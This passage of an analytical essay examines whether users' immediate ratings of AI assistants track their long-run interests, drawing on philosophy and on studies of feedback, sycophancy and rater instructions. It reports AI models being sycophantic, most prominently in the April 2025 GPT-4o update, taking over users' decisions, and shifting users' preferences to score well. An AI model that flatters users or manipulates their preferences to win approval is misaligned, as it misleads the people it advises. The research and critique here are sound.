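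In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) raises a similar worry about things that are good for their own sake. In his example, David is miserable in a foreign city and is about to turn on the radio because he doesn't know there is a music festival nearby. If David would go because he already loves music, Railton's account depends on David's present desires and so is less independent of his opinions than Railton wants. If only the fully informed David would love music, it is unclear why the actual David, who may feel nothing when he hears it, has a reason to go. And if we can't tell what the informed David would want without first knowing that music is good for David, the account is circular.

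Railton's third premise resolves part of this difficulty. The advisor considers what to want in David's actual position, and would hardly send him to a concert that would bore him. The difficulty remains if David could learn to love music, since the advisor must then decide how much weight to give tastes David doesn't yet have. Advice about careers, faith or having children often raises the same difficulty.

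### Asking for less than full information

Most of these problems come from requiring full information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments don't apply to theories based only on what someone would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. Rosati herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. In 1982 the economist John Harsanyi had also required only the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind.

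A fact is relevant here if learning it could change which answer the user prefers. For the job question, relevant facts might include how many months the savings would last, how long similar people take to find work, and whether the manager would agree to a transfer. The user can take these into account without living many different lives. Choosing between answers A and B also requires knowing much less than ranking every life open to the user would.

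The weaker standard has drawbacks. A user might endorse an answer after considering every available fact and still suffer because of something nobody could have known. Whoever chooses the facts also influences the result, since a list of only risks would lead most people to prefer B. And information may not be enough unless people also imagine what it means. In another case from *On the limits of idealized values*, Denny knows that donating $10,000 can be expected to save several lives but is inclined to buy a grand piano instead, though he would donate if he pictured those lives more vividly.

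crazy88's post makes a distinction that favors the weaker standard for feedback on AI. Philosophers such as Railton are trying to define what is good for someone, so a single counterexample is a serious problem. An AI developer needs only a method of finding out, to a reasonable level of accuracy, what is good for someone. The post makes this point about coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. It applies even more clearly to ratings, where any method only has to improve on a choice made within seconds of reading.

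### Why being glad afterwards is not enough

Experience can bring a person's wants somewhat closer to what an informed advisor would recommend. In Railton's continuation of the story, Lonnie drinks the milk, feels worse, and then happens upon a bottle of 7-Up because the sign looks familiar. He feels better the next day. After several such trips, he comes to want clear liquids when he is ill, without ever learning about dehydration. Railton thinks wants often adjust to interests in this way, and he expects that people usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do. But he also thinks the process is unreliable, especially when results are only indirectly linked to their causes, and that people can live a normal life without ever recognizing some of their most fundamental interests.

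A more basic problem is that a choice can change the person who later judges it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with the example of deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film. She realizes that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should work. This reasoning looks good, and it might seem to rest on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, someone should prefer something now if they reasonably expect that they will later reasonably prefer it, and that by then they will be at least as well informed and at least as good a judge as they are now.

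Harman argues that the principle is false, using the example of a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and prefer having had it. That preference will be entirely reasonable and won't rest on any false belief. But she should wait, because her life would go much better if she did. The preference becomes reasonable only once there is a child for her to love, so it can't guide her decision beforehand. If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too.

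Harman argues against choosing whichever option would make the person *more* glad later. In her example, Mary is just managing to support four children and a career, and a fifth child would leave her and the other children considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will be intensely glad, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence, whereas if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad to have been sensible. Comparing the strength of the two later ratings would therefore favor the worse choice.

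Harman thinks later gladness can be good evidence that a choice was better. This is true in the case of the paper, where she will be glad *because* working was better. Gladness isn't good evidence if it would be unreasonable, or if it would come from misleading information, attachment to someone, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Her clearest example is a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices and feel very happy about them.

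Attachment and identity can affect how a user later rates an ordinary conversation about work. If answer A persuades the user to quit and go freelance, a year later they may have new friends and a new idea of who they are, and be unable to imagine having stayed. If answer B persuades them to stay, they may become just as attached to their colleagues and a promotion. The user would later rate either answer highly, so the rating would not show which answer was better.

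Harman considers a stricter test, under which someone should do what they would be glad to have done and would regret not having done. None of her cases is a counterexample to it, though she leaves open whether others might be. But to apply the test to advice, a developer would need to know how the user would feel after either choice, and can observe only how the user feels after the choice they made.

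People can also become content with a choice because they have no way out of it. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, as in the fable of the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. A user who stays in a bad job for lack of alternatives may stop wanting a better one and give the advice to stay a high rating. It is easy to apply this label too freely. Harman cites Elizabeth Barnes, who criticizes the view that deaf people who are glad to be deaf are merely making the best of things. Harman agrees that their preference isn't misguided, but doesn't think this shows that deafness is no worse than hearing. A later preference can be reasonable and still be poor evidence about what the person should have chosen earlier.

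### When the assistant changes the person

An assistant that talks to someone every day can influence what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of psychology research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less. The effect is most common when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain, as they may well be for someone asking a chatbot whether to quit a job.

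*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) models this problem mathematically. Standard reinforcement learning uses a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. The paper adds a variable θ for the person's current preferences and lets the AI's actions change it. The same event can then score differently under R_θ and R_θ′.

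Suppose the user with the job begins by caring mostly about security. After months of cheerful talk from the assistant about freelancing, the user cares mostly about adventure. The user might score the options like this:

| | Staying | Quitting |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | 1 | −3 |
| Later preferences | −2 | 4 |

An assistant that does not change the user's preferences can score at most 1. One that changes them and encourages quitting can score 4 by the later preferences, although that result scores −3 by the earlier ones. If developers train an assistant to maximize the later score, they reward it for changing the user's preferences.

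Carroll and colleagues compared eight natural definitions of what it would mean for an AI to be aligned with someone whose preferences change. Each could allow undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be practical. Kanwal and Tran explain that one cautious definition permits only actions at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. This rules out encouraging the user to quit, because quitting is worse than staying under their earlier preferences. But doing nothing is always permitted, so an assistant following this definition would often do nothing. In Kanwal and Tran's summary, RLHF gives more weight to people's preferences after the interaction, when the assistant may already have influenced them.

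Kanwal and Tran propose judging a whole course of events, written τ, which includes the assistant's actions and how the person's circumstances, beliefs and preferences change from time 0 to time T. They have the AI try to improve its estimate of the person's well-being, subject to several limits. The limit they call reflective endorsement is

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) < \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

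Here θ_T stands for the person's preferences at the end, and D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person then is with what happened. D_refl is high if, by those final preferences, some readily available change to what happened would have been better. The tolerance ε_refl is how much dissatisfaction the designer allows.

Kanwal and Tran do not specify an exact measure. A simple option is the gap between the best available score and the actual one. If the user above quits, the gap is 0 by the later preferences, since quitting was the better option, and 1 − (−3) = 4 by the earlier ones. With a tolerance of 1, the assistant's months of persuasion pass the test if T comes after the user's preferences have changed, but would fail if the test used the original preferences.

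Fixing the final self in this way does not settle which T to use. The new freelancer might be delighted after six months, broke after two years and content again after ten. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on the date, and mention requiring endorsement over a period as one alternative. Designers would also have to decide how to learn about the person's dissatisfaction, which events count as changeable, and how to combine conflicting wants the person has at the end.

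The formula is also closer to later approval than to reflective endorsement as defined at the start of this section, because it doesn't require the final self to be well informed. Another of Kanwal and Tran's limits is that the person's factual errors should not be expected to grow, but it doesn't require anyone to correct them. A tenant who never learns that the law entitled them to twice the deposit could therefore be satisfied at time T, and the assistant's failure to mention it would pass both tests.

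To prevent manipulation, Kanwal and Tran also limit how far and how fast the assistant may shift someone's preferences. They compare the preferences expected at each time t under the assistant's policy π with those expected under a baseline policy π₀:

$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The function d measures the distance between the two, and the designer caps it both at any one time and in total over the whole period. These caps would restrict the months of talk about freelancing, but they would equally restrict an assistant that helped someone lose interest in gambling. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention doesn't suit cases such as addiction, and that designers have to make a value judgment about which changes are improvements.

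### What counts as long-run interests

A user's long-run interests are what is good for the user over weeks or years. Later well-being, goals met, regret and informed approval are all evidence about these interests, but each can mislead. Even for Railton, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, and his informed self's wishes only reflect those facts.

AI companies already appeal to endorsement in documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, treats a user's reliance on the assistant as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills might regret being handed the answer. Claude has to guess what the user would endorse, usually from a few messages.

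Momentary feelings are a good guide to a user's long-run interests when the user mainly wants to enjoy the conversation, but a poor one when the user wants advice. Remembered judgments can reflect what an exchange led to, but how the exchange ended and what the user doesn't know distort them. Reflective judgments are usually the best guide if the relevant facts are available and the user's values are fairly stable. They become less reliable when the advice changes those values.

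| Case | At the time | Looking back | On reflection | Best guide to long-run interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant tells an amusing story with a flat ending | Good | Dull | Good | The momentary judgment, since enjoyment was the purpose |
| Tedious questions lead to a sound letter to the landlord | Mediocre | Good | Good | The remembered or reflective judgment |
| A pleasant conversation produces a letter citing the wrong law | Good | Good | Bad | The reflective judgment, once the user knows the law |
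| The assistant bluntly and correctly warns that a business plan will lose money | Bad | Bad | Good | The reflective judgment |
| Months of encouragement turn a cautious employee into a happy freelancer | Good | Good | Depends on whether earlier or later values count | None alone; health, income and relationships also provide evidence |

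## Where immediate approval and later results come apart

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users when the facts or their own interests didn't support it. It also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A user who asked whether to quit a job after an argument with their manager would probably have received something like answer A. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

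A few days later, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On May 2, it explained in more detail that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

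Before releasing the update, OpenAI let a small number of users try it and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it, and the company's other tests looked good, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The company had trained the model partly on immediate approval and then relied on immediate approval to check the result, so the check was likely to miss any flaw that users enjoyed.

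OpenAI made several changes at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. The company also gave no figures on what happened to people who acted on the model's encouragement. It reversed the update after monitoring early use, including user feedback, for a few days, so quick reactions may have helped expose the problem as well as cause it.

OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

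### Approval of conversations that could mislead

Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They had a Claude model label each conversation for three risks, which they call distortion *potential*. The user might form false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgments in place of their own, or let the AI take over actions that should express the user's values. They also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written.

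They then compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share across all rated conversations.

| What the AI might distort | Example | Approval when the risk was moderate or severe | Approval when there were signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms that a user's colleagues are conspiring against them | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | The assistant declares a partner "toxic" and tells the user to leave | Above average | Below average |
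| Actions | The assistant writes a message to an ex-partner and the user sends it unchanged | Above average | Below average |

The result for beliefs resembles the case of the tenant whose letter cited the wrong law, because someone who still believes a false claim has no reason to complain about it. In the conversations with signs of distorted beliefs, some users had ended relationships or lost money, but most still held the belief. Users who had sent messages written by the assistant were more likely to see that something had gone wrong, and wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

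The low approval after distorted actions and value judgments partly results from the method. The researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and a user who has just expressed regret is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The finding shows that approval can fall once people see the results, but not how often it does, since many people never return to tell the assistant what happened. The cases they could detect were also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the researchers found signs of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,500 conversations, signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100, and no distorted value judgments.

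The above-average approval of risky conversations has other possible explanations. As Anthropic notes, people tend to leave ratings when a conversation is especially helpful or especially bad. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, adds that people who use AI for some tasks may rate more harshly than people who use it for others. Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval of risky conversations in every subject area, so a difference between programmers and people seeking relationship advice, for example, can't explain it. But people who look for reassurance might also give a thumbs up more readily than others discussing the same subject.

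Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a real and lasting wish to defer to the AI. They compare this to relying on a doctor, who could mislead a patient but may act entirely in the patient's interest. Some of the conversations they labeled risky may therefore have served the user well. Still, if users had noticed these risks and disliked them, approval should have been lower than average. A developer who relied on thumbs ratings to detect such conversations would probably miss many of them.

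### Does a preference model reward the same behavior?

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model directly. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that might tempt an assistant to take over the user's judgment. A smaller Claude model, instructed to encourage this behavior, wrote ten replies to each. The researchers kept the 360 conversations most likely to draw such "disempowering" replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of these, and Opus 4.5 labeled them. For example, if a user asked the assistant to settle a moral question, a direct verdict counted as disempowering, while helping the user consider their own values did not.

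The researchers used a method called best-of-N sampling, in which the preference model scores N replies to the same message and the highest-scoring one wins. Comparing more replies gives the preference model more influence over the result. Suppose a share p of the assistant's replies to some message are disempowering. A scorer that always avoided such replies would select one only if all N were disempowering, and a scorer that always favored them would select one unless none were:

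$$P_{\text{avoid}} = p^N \qquad\qquad P_{\text{favor}} = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If p is one half and N is 4, the winning reply is disempowering about 6% of the time with the first scorer and 94% of the time with the second. A scorer that favored neither kind of reply would give 50%.

Users who rated conversations appeared to favor disempowering replies, but the real preference model, which Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies, showed almost no preference for or against them. Using it to choose from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. An assistant that already tended to take over people's decisions would therefore probably keep doing so if developers trained it only with this model.

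The researchers chose the test conversations because they had drawn bad replies, so the results don't show how the preference model would behave in ordinary use. The labels were also noisy. Opus 4.5 sometimes labeled two replies differently for no apparent reason, or because one added a phrase like "but you know best" to otherwise identical advice.

### Three weeks with an assistant that agrees

Ratings from ordinary use can't show whether an agreeable assistant causes changes in a user's life. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested this with a randomized trial of 1,364 American adults. Some participants talked to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, some to a neutral version that gave several perspectives, and some to a challenging version that questioned them. A fourth group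 had no AI conversations. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose personal topics on which uncritical agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

After the conversations, people who used the sycophantic AI reported feeling better and more understood than people who used the neutral version. They also rated the conversations as more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. Their feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks. A developer who trained on any of these ratings would have rewarded the sycophantic version.

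But people who talked to the sycophantic AI reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, with a standardized effect size of 0.20. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

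The difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome, so the result needs repeating. They found no clear effect on how much time people spent with others, how well understood they felt by others, or how willing they were to admit they might be wrong. The three versions of the AI did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being either.

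Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends and family became less satisfying by comparison. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the effect on social satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the gap separately, so something else could have affected both the gap and social satisfaction.

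The trial also can't show how the sycophantic AI affected social satisfaction compared with having no AI. Participants without an AI completed only the first and last surveys, and the question about social satisfaction was in the surveys between them. The lower score could mean that the sycophantic AI made social life less satisfying or that the neutral AI made it more satisfying.

In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without being told which was which, and then chose the one they would most want to continue talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third it would have received in an even split. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A different question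 about the same conversations might therefore have produced a different winner. These were not the people in the three-week trial, so the results don't show whether people who prefer the sycophantic AI are also those whose social satisfaction would fall.

### When the appeal fades but people come back

The advantage of a warm personality can also shrink with use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At one extreme it told jokes, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, and at the other it was cold and formal.

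After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth conversation the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the others more so. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the kind developers use in training overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behavior. However, a developer who collected ratings on the last day would still have favored the relationship-seeking versions.

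Helpfulness ratings were steadier, with people rating the two kinds of AI as about equally helpful throughout the month. This suggests that asking whether an AI was helpful is safer than asking whether it was engaging, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that people rated the sycophantic AI as more helpful too. People who ask for advice may consider agreement a form of help.

The trial also gives reason to doubt that return visits show an AI is useful. Relationship-seeking AI made people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship, but after four weeks it had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. Across all versions, 23% of participants became more attached to the AI while liking it less. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) similarly treats repeated endorsement, more frequent requests for advice and lower satisfaction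 with human relationships as separate measures that can't replace one another.

Ratings can also rise as people learn to use a tool. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), novelty can inflate early ratings, but people in one long-term study found an AI tool more useful once they had become familiar with it and begun to customize its prompts. Developers therefore can't correct for the effect of time by lowering every early rating.

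### Advice that people followed without lasting benefit

In their trials, Ibrahim and Kirk mainly studied how an AI's manner affects people. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after people receive advice. They recruited 2,302 British adults, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o. The researchers varied whether the model was instructed to emphasize safety, whether it gave specific or general advice, and whether it had personal information about the user. A control group talked to the model about hobbies or interests instead.

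Two to three weeks after discussing a problem with the AI, about 75% of people reported following its advice. The figure was above 60% even for high-stakes advice. These results are less striking given that 59.5% of the control group reported following advice from a chat about hobbies. Some of the advice may also have been very easy to follow, and the researchers relied on self-reports.

Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining ten sets of questions about mood, sleep, anxiety, social life and other matters into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies, by 0.09. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so there was no sign that personal advice had done more good than casual conversation. The immediate measure was misleading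 in a different way from the ratings of sycophantic AI, because it made talking about problems look worse for people, although the difference soon disappeared.

People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than people who didn't. But this was equally true of the hobby group, and people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better anyway. Giving the AI personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and slightly improved well-being at the follow-up. But people who received personalized advice still ended up no better off than the hobby group.

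This lack of benefit isn't evidence of harm. About 6% to 8% of people in every group developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, so advice did not seem to make this more common. Nor does the trial show that the advice was useless. Every group had a conversation, so both kinds could in principle have helped equally, although well-being in both groups returned to roughly where it had started. A general well-being score could also miss a specific gain. Getting the deposit back might hardly change the tenant's answers about sleep and social life. Two or three weeks is also usually too short to judge advice about quitting a job.

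The participants had only one conversation each, and the researchers screened out potentially harmful replies. The results therefore provide little evidence about people in a crisis or people who ask an AI for advice every day. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a year-long study of cancer specialists in which Ehsan and co-authors found that immediate gains in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgment.

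### When quick ratings are informative

Immediate ratings still contain useful information. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI maintained that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is likely to be true when users can see the problem themselves, such as code that doesn't run or a reply that ignores the question. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report weeks later that they had. Their immediate ratings of how safe or concrete the advice was did not clearly predict whether they would report following it.

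The best evidence here on whether satisfaction reflects usefulness comes from a career coaching trial. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) asked employed adults to set three goals for the coming month. One group set them with an AI coach, another first answered written questions on similar topics, and a third had no support. Participants rated the experience from 0 to 10 on a common customer satisfaction measure right after setting their goals, and reported their progress two weeks later.

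Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.30 with progress among the 323 people in the analysis. This correlation is modest, accounting for about 9% of the variation, but it was stronger than those for how accountable people felt (0.19) and how specific their goals were (0.14). Some of it may reflect motivation, since a person who is eager to change may both enjoy the session more and work harder afterwards.

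Satisfaction was less reliable for deciding which kind of support worked best. The table gives the AI coach's advantage over each alternative as a standardized effect size.

| Measure | AI coach against no support | AI coach against written questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the session | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Satisfaction two weeks later | 0.32 | Not statistically significant |
| Progress toward goals after two weeks | 0.33 | 0.08, not statistically significant |

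The immediate ratings correctly placed the AI coach ahead of no support but exaggerated its advantage. They also placed it well ahead of the written questions, although the two groups made almost the same progress. A developer could reasonably use low ratings to find sessions that had failed particular users. But a developer who used average ratings to choose between the coach and the written questions would have paid for a chatbot that people enjoyed more but that helped them about as much over two weeks.

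## Asking raters to consider the consequences

The easiest way for a developer to change what a rating records is to add a sentence asking raters to consider the consequences. This doesn't require building new software or contacting anyone weeks later. It helps users only if the sentence changes raters' choices and the new choices are better guides to users' long-run interests. There is fair evidence that raters' choices change, but much less that the new choices are better.

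### A clause that reversed a preference

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied people who ask AI to settle personal questions. The paper calls an answer oracular if it gives the user an interpretation, a decision or a ready-made message. A less oracular answer gives the user information or helps them reason. In the job example, answer A is oracular because it tells the user to quit, and answer B mostly isn't.

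The researchers trained four small language models to give less oracular answers, then tested whether people liked the result. They showed 198 people ten prompts each, with one answer from before the training and one from after it. They used only pairs in which an AI judge had found the newer answer less oracular. Half the participants, chosen at random, picked the answer they would prefer, and they chose the less oracular one 46% of the time. The researchers asked the other half to imagine wanting to think the matter through and reach their own interpretation before choosing. This group chose the less oracular answer 53% of the time.

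Seven points is a small difference, but the two figures fall on opposite sides of 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference model fitted to these average shares would set the less oracular answer's score above or below the other's by

$$\ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} \approx -0.16 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \ln\frac{0.53}{0.47} \approx 0.12$$

One clause in the instructions could therefore decide whether training makes an assistant more or less inclined to make people's decisions for them.

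Cheng and colleagues tested each share against an even split (p = 0.006 and p = 0.048) but did not report a test of one against the other. With roughly 990 choices in each group, a seven-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance if every choice were independent. But each person made ten choices, and someone who likes firm advice probably likes it every time, so the uncertainty is larger than the number of choices suggests. The wording probably mattered, though the true value of the share measured at 53% could easily be 50%.

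The longer question names the goal that the less oracular answers were built to meet, so even a much larger effect would not show that this question serves users better. Suppose a restaurant asked diners which of two soups they would prefer if they wanted less salt. Their choices would show whether they could identify the less salty soup, but not whether they wanted less salt or would be healthier for it. The figure of 53% is surprisingly low given such a strong hint. Some raters may have ignored the hint, or found that a firm opinion gave them something to argue with. The less oracular answers may also have been worse in other respects. When Cheng and colleagues scored answers with an existing preference model, the models that had become least oracular got the lowest scores.

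The researchers also did not measure whether either kind of answer led to better decisions. The participants only read strangers' questions and made their choices.

Another result from the same paper suggests that a vague appeal to the long run may do little. Language models gave fewer oracular answers when the researchers told them that the user wanted to figure the matter out alone. Telling them to infer the user's long-term goals before answering made no significant difference. People may respond differently, but a developer who writes "consider the user's long-term interests" should check whether the instruction has any effect.

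### Recommending what people ideally want

Designers of recommendation systems have a similar problem. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a model by Anwar and Hardt in which a system exploits temptation by steering people to options they click on but don't find satisfying.

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tried to close this gap by asking 898 people to rate how much they would "actually" want to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the ratings to train models to predict both kinds of preference for new people. In the main experiment, they recommended one article to each person. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences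 was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

Everyone then read the recommended article, including people who said they would rather have had a random one. The table compares the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have recommended different articles. Every row except the first shows averages on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
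|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

This experiment goes further than the one by Cheng and colleagues, because the researchers built a recommendation system from the answers to each question and tested it on other people. The system built from answers about ideals got fewer clicks, and people enjoyed its recommendations less but valued them more.

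Still, Khambatta and colleagues measured everything in one sitting, so they couldn't check whether people who felt better off after reading finance tips later saved any money. Someone who thinks they ought to read about pensions will probably say that reading an article about them was worthwhile, whether or not the article was good. What people "ideally" want also resembles Frankfurt's second-order desires and has the same weakness: a person can sincerely wish to be someone who reads about pensions because other people admire it.

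### Training raters and talking with them first

A developer can train raters as well as reword the question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches. Participants judged pairs of short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted one point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50.

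One way to judge a path is to add up the points earned along it, which the researchers call its partial return. Another is to calculate its regret, meaning how many points its decisions cost compared with the best possible play. If V is the most points a player can still earn from a given position, and nothing in the game depends on chance, then

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big[\text{points on the path} + V(\text{end})\big]$$

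Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal, where V is 50 − 5 = 45. One path wanders three moves away and picks up two coins. It earns −1 and ends eight moves from the goal, where V is 42, so its regret is 45 − (−1 + 42) = 4. A path straight toward the goal earns −3 and ends two moves away, where V is 48, so its regret is 0. Someone who counts only the points on the screen would prefer the wandering path, but someone who also considers where each path leads would prefer the direct one.

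Changing the question had small effects, and each group had only nine people. Participants who were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" paid slightly more attention to the points on the path than those asked which they preferred. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making", which was meant to make people think about regret, had no clear effect. People seemed to judge paths that way already, which left less room for change. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to make people consider expected results instead shifted their choices significantly toward the quality of the decisions.

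Training worked better. Ten people who learned to calculate regret, and practiced with feedback, made judgments that followed it much more closely than untrained people's did. But when another group learned the method in one game and then judged paths in a different game, the training in regret had no clear effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculations had tired this group out.

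These participants could also work out V(end), because they knew the rules and the value of everything on the board. People who rate advice have no such figure, for example when the job question leads to a user who has quit and has four months of savings.

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had a language model talk with people about their values before they labeled examples. In one study, 21 people judged whether a character picking apples in a small simulated orchard was behaving respectfully. After each person commented on a few examples, the language model guessed which features they were using to judge, suggested others they might consider and asked whether these mattered to them. A language model then used the conversation to predict how the person would label new examples.

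The version with the reflective conversation was right 68% of the time, against 59% for a version that used people's comments on examples without the conversation. In a second study, nine people made decisions for a self-driving car in moral dilemmas, and the figures were 65% and 53%. The conversations took 16 to 18 minutes on average, far longer than most ratings take.

These percentages measure how well the system predicted the labels people gave after the conversation. Some participants said the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect, so part of the improvement could have come from people adopting distinctions the system had offered them. This might be real reflection, since people often work out what they think by discussing it. It might equally be a mild form of the influence on preferences that Carroll and colleagues modeled. Blair and colleagues did not test whether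 reflecting left anyone better off.

### How well people predict feelings

Asking raters to consider consequences relies on their ability to foresee them. Psychologists call the prediction of future feelings affective forecasting. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review written for people choosing which global problems to work on, concludes that people are good at predicting whether an event will feel good or bad. They are worse at predicting how strongly they will feel and for how long, and usually overestimate both.

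For example, kidney patients expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100 after a year, but reported a rise of 15. People also misjudge strangers. In another study covered by the review, healthy people rated their own happiness at 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 9, and guessed 3.9 for people with a chronic illness such as diabetes or asthma, who reported 5.9. A paid rater is in much the same position as the healthy people, because they have to imagine a stranger's life after quitting.

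Raters can reject some answers knowing only which of the resulting feelings are good and which are bad. They don't need a precise forecast to see that advice to stop taking heart medication is dangerous. But quitting a job brings both relief and worry, so raters also have to judge how strong each feeling will be and how long it will last. Suppose a rater expects the user to feel relief worth 3 points a month and money worries worth −2, both for a year. The total is 36 − 24 = 12, which favors quitting. If the relief fades after three months, the total is 9 − 24 = −15. The rater correctly predicted both feelings but chose the wrong answer by overestimating how long the relief would last.

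The user might judge the consequences better than a paid rater, but would still be prone to projection bias, the tendency to exaggerate how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. A user who is furious with their manager on Monday evening may expect to care just as much in March.

### Thinking about the rest of life

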